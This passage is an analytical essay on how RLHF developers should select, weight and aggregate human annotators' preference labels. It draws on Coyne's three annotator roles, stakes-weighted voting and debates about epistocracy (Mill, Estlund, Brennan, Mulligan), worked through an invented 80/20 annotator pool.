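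Annotators who know the rule may also misreport their preferences. When 60% of people rank X > Y > Z and the rest rank Y > Z > X, Borda picks Y. If just over a third of the first group falsely put Y last, Y's score drops below X's score of 0.6 and X wins. Population-proportional alignment limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. A group with a share *w* of the population can never raise its favourite's probability above (1 + *w*)/2, and in the three-response example B can't raise Y above its 30%. On the film data, misreporting by one group raised its favourite's probability by 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF, and by about 0.1 points under the proportional method with a moderate *β*.

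*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that MaxMin-RLHF gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. It also shows that under a method that maximises average welfare, one strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about. In the worst case, any method that removes all incentives to misreport achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average welfare with *k* annotators. The paper's alternative estimates each annotator's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature, which leaves only a small incentive to misreport if every annotator labels enough varied data.

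Drawing one annotator at random and following that person's choice removes the incentive to misreport, because a lie can only make the result worse for the liar. It also gives B's answer 30% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss of average welfare has no upper limit, since the lottery will usually follow a majority with a weak preference even if this badly harms a minority. That pattern did not arise in their four datasets, which included Community Alignment, and the lottery lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare.

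## Which justification supports which weighting and aggregation rule

On a divisive item, the rules just described give group B anything from none of the outputs to half of them. Which result is right depends on why the developer consults annotators. Coyne's three roles for annotators (extending the designers' judgement, giving evidence and exercising authority) imply different pools, weights and rules. A fourth justification, from political philosophy, is that people should have influence in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose.

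### Extending the designers' judgement

Designers cannot judge hundreds of thousands of responses themselves, so they may hire annotators to judge as they would. The developer should then recruit people who think like the designers, measure their accuracy on questions the designers have answered, and weight each person's vote by the log-odds of that accuracy. Agreement with the designers is a valid check because their opinions are the target. Since the target is a single set of opinions, disagreement between annotators is mostly noise, and a weighted majority vote removes much of it.

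OpenAI's recruitment for InstructGPT closely fits this description. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the researchers labelled prompts and responses for sensitive content, ranked several responses to the same prompt, and compared candidates' labels and rankings with their own. They also graded candidates' own written answers from 1 to 7. The people they hired could ask them about hard cases in a shared chat room.

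Suppose the researchers in the invented example share group A's views. If a share *d* of the test items is divisive, a member of B should match the researchers on 0.9 − 0.8*d* of the items. This expected score falls below OpenAI's approximate cutoff of 75% once 19% of the items are divisive. With 40% divisive items it is 58%, and a long enough test would exclude all of B. B's answer would then have only 10% support, all of it from A's mistakes. If the researchers shared B's views, the same cutoff would exclude all 80 members of A.

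Neither result is a flaw if the developer wants the designers' judgement, because population shares don't affect what the designers think. But it would be a mistake to describe the resulting model as reflecting public opinion.

### Giving evidence

Annotators can also act as witnesses, whose disagreement gives a designer some reason to reconsider, whereas a stand-in who disagrees can simply be corrected. Coyne distinguishes evidence about facts from evidence about what a community thinks, and the two call for nearly opposite methods.

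For questions of fact, the developer needs annotators who know the subject, weighted by their accuracy on independently checked answers. Agreement between annotators is some evidence of quality, because people who track the same fact should converge, but they can also share a misconception. Combining the labels into one is usually enough, since Condorcet's reasoning applies. If outside checks show that B's members are the specialists, the weights computed earlier give B's answer 60% support and it wins, but if they are mistaken, it gets 13%.

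Some facts are easier to see from one social position than another. Coyne points out that people often need to be in the affected group to anticipate how a response could harm them. A pool for finding harms therefore needs members of many groups, though not necessarily in proportion to their numbers. Averaging their judgements would defeat the purpose of recruiting them. Twenty members of B may be enough to notice a harm that A overlooks, but their warning would be lost in a majority vote of the whole pool.

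Coyne treats the annotators in Anthropic's 2022 data collection as giving evidence. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They spot-checked the workers' writing because this was simpler than checking labels. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also judge well, and hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter filtering.

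Not filtering by agreement with researchers suits this aim, but the appeal to the crowd is weaker than it sounds because roughly 20 people supplied most of the data. The person holding the conversation was also the sole judge of each pair, so errors could cancel only when different people judged similar pairs.

Collecting labels as evidence about a community is closer to running an opinion poll. The developer needs a representative pool with post-stratification weights and should keep the whole label distribution, because disagreement is part of what the poll measures. Agreement among annotators is therefore not a valid check. In the invented pool, the result is that 34% of the population would vote for B's answer, or that 30% prefer it once the developer has removed random error.

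The wording of the question has to match this use. If the developer asks which response most people would prefer, a well-informed member of B will pick A's answer. Support for B's answer then falls to 10%, all of it from mistakes, even though nobody has lied. Such answers are useful as predictions of the majority's view, but a developer who reads them as a tally of preferences will conclude that almost nobody holds B's view.

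### Exercising authority

A witness gives the developer a reason to believe something, whereas annotators in Coyne's third role give the developer a reason to act, because of who they are. He compares them to a small legislature, which can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer.

A single crowdworker has no such standing. Coyne suggests that annotators acquire it when they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer accepts their authority. A government does something similar when it sets up an independent agency and then does not interfere with it.

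These conditions favour choosing the panel by lottery and giving each member an equal vote. Post-stratifying a pool of volunteers can estimate public opinion equally well, but it has a weaker claim to authority because most of the population had no chance to take part. A lottery has the same weakness when it draws from a platform's existing workers.

The panel's job is to set the standard, so agreement among its members or with the designers is not a valid check. Correcting for random error improves a poll's estimate of what people think, but it needs more care in a binding vote, where it replaces the choices people made with the ones the developer believes they meant.

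Coyne leaves the aggregation rule open. He notes that majority rule is the default way to settle disagreements, and that people have more reason to accept it when they vote on many issues and can expect to be in the majority on some of them. In the invented pool, B gets its way on shared items, where nobody opposes it, but loses every divisive one. B therefore lacks this added reason to accept majority rule, which strengthens the case for a proportional rule or a guaranteed minimum. Majority rule would be easier to justify if the divisive items split people along different lines, so that everyone won some of them.

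### Counting people by what is at stake

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it, meaning how much the outcome affects their interests. On this view, people with nothing at stake get no formal say, and votes should be equal only when a decision affects everyone about equally.

They prove that weighting votes this way can select the outcome with the greatest social benefit. Let *Iᵢ(x)* measure how well person *i*'s interests fare under option *x*, and let *f* be an increasing function that may flatten out at higher values. In a vote between *x* and *y*, person *i* gets the weight

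wᵢ = |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

If everyone votes for the option that serves their interests, *x* wins when the total gain of those who prefer it exceeds the total loss of the rest, or equivalently, when the sum of *f(Iᵢ)* is higher under *x*. Each option has one such sum, so the votes cannot produce a cycle in which *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z* and *z* beats *x*.

The shape of *f* determines how much priority the worse-off receive. If *f* is the square root, someone who rises from 1 to 4 has a stake of 1, and so does someone who rises from 100 to 121. A gain of 3 for the first person therefore counts as much as a gain of 21 for the second.

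If votes in the invented example are weighted by stakes as well as population share, B's answer wins on a divisive item when each member of B has more than 2.33 times as much at stake as each member of A. When they have three times as much at stake, post-stratification and stakes together give each member of B a weight of 4.5 and each member of A a weight of 0.875, and B's answer wins with 55% of the weighted vote. A's answer would win if both groups had similar stakes, as they might on an item about the tone of a joke.

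Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a planner who knows the stakes still needs a vote, because stakes measure how much people are affected, not which option is better for them. A developer might know that advice about a disability benefit matters most to people who could claim it, without knowing which of two answers they would prefer.

Measuring the stakes is harder. Each person's weight would have to change from item to item, because it depends on their stake in that pair of options. Stakes also have to be compared between people, which can't be done from preference pairs alone. Asking annotators how much they care won't solve this, since they can exaggerate, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that strong feelings alone do not justify more power.

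In a cruder but practical version, the developer sets weights by subject. Gordon and colleagues, for example, suggest giving women more jury seats for comments about women. The principle itself is also disputed. Angell and Huseby argue in *The All Affected Principle* that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's version faces serious objections, and they defend a rival way of weighting votes that they ground in personal autonomy.

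### The five cases compared

The table treats evidence about facts and evidence about a community separately, because they lead to different methods.

| Justification | Who should judge | Annotator weight | Is agreement a valid check? | Aggregation rule | Divisive item in the 80/20 pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers do | Log-odds of accuracy on the designers' answers | Yes, with the designers | Weighted majority | The designers' preferred answer wins |
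| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Log-odds of accuracy on independently checked answers | Partly, if errors are independent | Weighted majority | B's answer has 60% support if B's members are specialists, 13% if they are mistaken |
| Evidence about a community | A representative pool | Post-stratification | No | Label distribution | B's answer has 34% support, or 30% without random error |
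| Authority | A representative panel, ideally drawn by lot | Equal within the panel | No | Majority, or a proportional rule if one group keeps losing | A's answer always wins, or B's appears in about 30% of outputs |
| Stakes | Everyone affected | Population weight times stake in that item | No | Weighted majority | B's answer wins if B's stakes are more than 2.33 times A's |

A developer does not have to choose one row for everything. Coyne recommends separating the qualities that annotators judge and collecting data on each in the way that suits it:

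- On style, such as an excited or neutral tone, he favours extending the designers' judgement, because it is their product and no correct answer exists.
- On whether a medicine dose is right, annotators should give evidence about facts.
- On whether a song lyric is offensive, they should give evidence about the community's standards.
- On whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, he favours a representative panel. The election had a winner, but whether a chatbot should discuss it is a question of democratic legitimacy.

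This avoids applying one weight per person to very different items, but it gives considerable influence to whoever sorts the items. If the developer classifies a disputed question about gender as a matter of style, the public loses its say on it. Coyne also leaves open how to combine the results when criteria such as accuracy and inoffensiveness conflict, though he notes that developers who train on a single overall score already make that trade-off implicitly.

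### Mixtures that contradict themselves

Coyne calls mixing authority and extension inconsistent. A representative panel has authority because it is independent of the designers, and choosing its members because they agree with the designers destroys that independence.

Removing people who disagree with the rest of the panel does similar damage, and demographic checks may not reveal it. Suppose a developer recruits 70 people from A and 30 from B to match the population, and five of the 30 share A's views. With the usual 10% error rate, B's answer has 30% support on divisive items. The developer then removes the 20 people who agree least with the others. All 20 will come from the 25 who hold B's view, leaving ten people from B, five of whom share A's views. Reweighting restores the 70/30 split, but support for B's answer falls to 22%.

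Combining extension and evidence usually fails too, because annotators cannot follow both the designers' opinions and an independent standard when the two differ. Coyne makes an exception for designers who themselves want to follow some other standard. For example, if they want the model to respect the community's sense of what is offensive, they should choose annotators who know the community, even if those annotators disagree with the designers.

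This exception could explain a puzzling part of OpenAI's screening. For legal reasons, the company did not hire on demographic criteria, so it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge for sensitive speech. The question makes sense if the researchers wanted to catch insults they might miss themselves, though Coyne sees it as a lapse into treating annotators as witnesses. If that was their aim, the agreement test worked against it, because a candidate who recognised a slur the researchers had overlooked would lose marks.

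Authority and evidence are easier to combine. Coyne cites Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts carry weight both because they tend to be accurate and because the jurors are chosen at random. A developer could likewise choose a panel at random and replace only people who fail attention checks that do not depend on their opinions, drawing each replacement from the same stratum.

Vague instructions can also mix the roles unintentionally. OpenAI told annotators to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, without saying by whose standard. Suppose half of B's annotators in the invented pool report their own preferences while the other half guess that the company wants A's answer. Raw support for B's answer falls from 26% to 18%. Reweighting by group cannot fully correct for this, because the labels do not record which annotators reported their own preferences and which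 guessed the company's.

Coyne's last concern is how developers describe their methods. If a company calls its annotators representatives of the public but selects and corrects them to match its own views, it appears to share responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping nearly all the control.

### Mill's extra votes and the demographic objection

The political counterpart of competence weighting is plural voting, which John Stuart Mill proposed in the nineteenth century. Everyone would have at least one vote, and better-educated people would have more. According to Estlund (2003), in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Mill wanted to stop the most numerous class from legislating for itself, and he also believed political institutions should recognise that some opinions are worth more than others. Estlund coined the word "epistocracy" for rule by those who know best.

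Estlund grants that a well-educated population would govern more wisely than a poorly educated one. His "demographic objection" is that the educated people within a population may still not be wiser than the rest. For example, if people who seek education are more racist than others, their racism might cancel the benefit of their education.

Estlund argues that two kinds of feature would remain uncorrected even if the extra votes went to a subset of educated people that matched the population by race, class and gender. Some are known but hard to measure, such as racism itself. Others are features nobody has thought of that might correlate with education and distort judgement.

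He doesn't claim to know that such features exist. He relies on a standard of political justification: people who live under a system of rule should be able to accept its grounds unless their objections are unreasonable. He thinks suspicion of a privileged group's hidden biases is often reasonable, and that this is enough to defeat the scheme.

The statistical half of this argument applies to annotators. Annotators may differ in Estlund's hidden features from people in the same stratum who did not take part, and post-stratification cannot correct for that difference. Anthropic's preference for crowdworkers who wrote well is rather like Mill's preference for the educated. Good writers may judge responses better, but they may also like long, polished answers more than most users do, and matching them to the population by age and sex would not remove that taste.

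### When selecting for competence selects for error

Ingham and Wiens generalize the objection by distinguishing cause from correlation. Even if knowledge makes each person more likely to vote correctly, knowledgeable people may not be more likely to vote correctly than others. They compare this with statins, which lower the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have a higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to patients already at risk.

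Choosing only informed people can lower accuracy even if information makes each person more accurate. Suppose uninformed partisans judge correctly 50% of the time and uninformed non-partisans 70%, and that being informed raises everyone's accuracy by ten percentage points. Suppose also that partisans, because they enjoy politics, make up 80% of informed people and only 20% of the uninformed. The informed are then right 64% of the time and the uninformed 66%.

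Ingham and Wiens describe two sources of this bias. Some people have better opportunities to become competent, for instance through university, and the same background shapes their politics. Others have stronger motives to become competent, such as wanting facts to use in arguments. The harmful trait can be a justified attitude. Members of a minority may rightly distrust a party with a racist past, and so vote against it even in an election where it is the better choice. If minority members are less likely to pass the competence test, the test changes the result for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

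They conclude only that nobody has given good reason to expect rule by the competent to be better, not that it would be worse. *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* (2025) argues that the same reasoning counts against some democratic reforms, since giving more power to people who now have less could also bring in traits that harm decisions. For a developer, this means that doubts about competence scores do not prove that equal weights are more accurate, so equal weights need support from fairness or from measurement.

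### Brennan's replies

Jason Brennan, a defender of epistocracy, separates two versions of the demographic objection in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* One says that unequal representation is unfair in itself, and the other says that it will produce bad results for people who are already disadvantaged.

In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy*, Brennan answers the charge of unfairness by arguing that real elections have the same defect. Advantaged people vote at higher rates, even where voting is compulsory, so legally equal votes do not give groups equal influence. Pooled preference data is closely analogous, because it nominally counts every pair equally but gives the most influence to whoever supplies the most pairs. Brennan's reply does little to support Mill's plural voting, however, which comes seventh when Brennan ranks eight systems from least to most extra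 power for advantaged groups.

Brennan replies that the prediction of bad results depends on questionable empirical assumptions. One is that people vote in their own interest, which he argues they mostly do not. Ingham and Wiens answer that selfishness is only one of many traits that could cause such results, as the example of justified distrust shows.

Brennan also prefers systems that he thinks mostly avoid the objection, such as enlightened-preference voting, which estimates how people would vote if they were informed. Ingham and Wiens object that these estimates can control only for traits that someone has measured.

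The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra proposed an enfranchisement lottery, in which only a random sample of citizens may vote, after taking part in exercises meant to make them more competent. Brennan would also require them to pass these exercises. Ingham and Wiens argue that if everyone in the sample takes part without having to pass, the voters differ from the public only in being better prepared. A pass mark, they argue, reintroduces selection and favours people who share the outlook of whoever wrote the briefing materials and the exam.

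The same distinction applies to annotator training. In the earlier case where B's members err more often because they work in a second language, weighting by accuracy cut B's share of the weight to 13.6%. Translating the instructions could lower their error rate to A's without reducing their weight.

### Mulligan's competence scores without an answer key

Mulligan (2018), in *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, defends a version of Mill's scheme with log-odds weights. He rejects voting exams, partly because nobody knows what should be on them, and considers education a reasonable but imperfect proxy for competence. He would instead infer competence from people's voting records using a procedure called Q, which is essentially the simple version of the Dawid–Skene algorithm with past elections as the items.

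Mulligan simulates seven voters with competences from 25% to 90% in 11 elections. A simple majority vote gives the correct result in six, and a vote weighted using Q gives it in all 11. But Q estimates the best voter's competence at 99% instead of 90%, which more than doubles her weight, from 2.20 to 4.60. Q also gives three of the seven voters negative weights, so their votes for an option count against it. This is hard to reconcile with Mill's promise of at least one vote for everybody.

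Mulligan argues that egalitarians need not worry about Q, because if citizens are about equally competent, the data will show it and the procedure will give them equal votes. The invented pool is a counterexample. Everyone in it errs on 10% of items, but the algorithm estimates accuracies of 90% for A and 58% for B because it counts B's different preferences as mistakes. Q's main assumption, that a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than wrong, does not prevent this.

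Mulligan limits his argument to groups that share an objective and disagree only about how to reach it, such as doctors choosing a treatment. He distinguishes this from social choice, in which people want different things and no option is objectively correct. He adds that even a very thin shared aim, such as justice, is enough for a group to count as sharing an objective. This makes the argument risky to apply to annotation, because groups A and B may both want "helpful" responses but mean different things by the word, and the developer cannot tell from their votes whether they share an aim.

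He also thinks it is an advantage that people could not work out their own competence scores, because this would spare them humiliating comparisons. The same secrecy would keep B's annotators from discovering that they had lost most of their influence.

### Which arguments apply to annotators

The warning about selection applies fully to annotators, because it is a statistical point that doesn't depend on anyone holding power. It applies whenever a developer selects or weights people by a stand-in for good judgement, such as education, writing ability or a test on different material. Ingham and Wiens note that it fails if competence is spread almost at random through the population, or if the traits that go with competence do no harm to the decision in question. Their example is engineers choosing between bridge designs, where race or class probably has no effect on who picks the better one.

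Developers can also measure annotators' accuracy directly, for example by checking whether code runs or a dose is safe. Electoral reformers usually can't, because people don't agree on which past votes were correct, so political competence tests have to measure something else. Accuracy on a random sample of the same kind of item already includes the effect of every hidden trait. In the example with partisans, measured accuracy would give informed people a weight of 0.58 and uninformed people 0.66, so the developer would not mistakenly favor the informed. This method doesn't work for items without a correct answer.

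The force of the arguments from fairness and respect depends on the annotators' role. Someone who fails a screening test loses paid work, which is much less serious than losing a vote, and a company choosing its product's tone does not normally owe the public a justification that everyone can accept. Users who dislike the result can switch to another chatbot. However, Brighouse and Fleurbaey warn that leaving is a poor substitute for having a say when a decision has to reflect people's interests in some detail. Switching also does not help people who are affected by how others use the chatbot. Once a developer claims that a panel has authority to decide, the arguments about unequal votes apply to its members much as they do to citizens.

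Brighouse and Fleurbaey give the clearest reason to keep expertise out of the weights when annotators' interests differ. Technical knowledge helps a person judge whether a policy will achieve its goal, but it does not give her the right to speak for other people's interests. Experts should influence the result by persuading others with reasons before the vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept extra votes for the better informed only where everyone wants the same thing, a condition that log-odds weights also require.

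In most annotation projects, annotators don't discuss their choices, so experts have no chance to persuade the others. A developer can partly make up for this by having specialists check the factual claims in each pair and showing every annotator the findings before they choose. In the earlier example of responses that depend on medical facts, the estimate of what an informed population would prefer relied on five informed members of B. Briefing a representative panel would test that estimate directly, because B's full 30% of the votes would come from people who had seen the facts.
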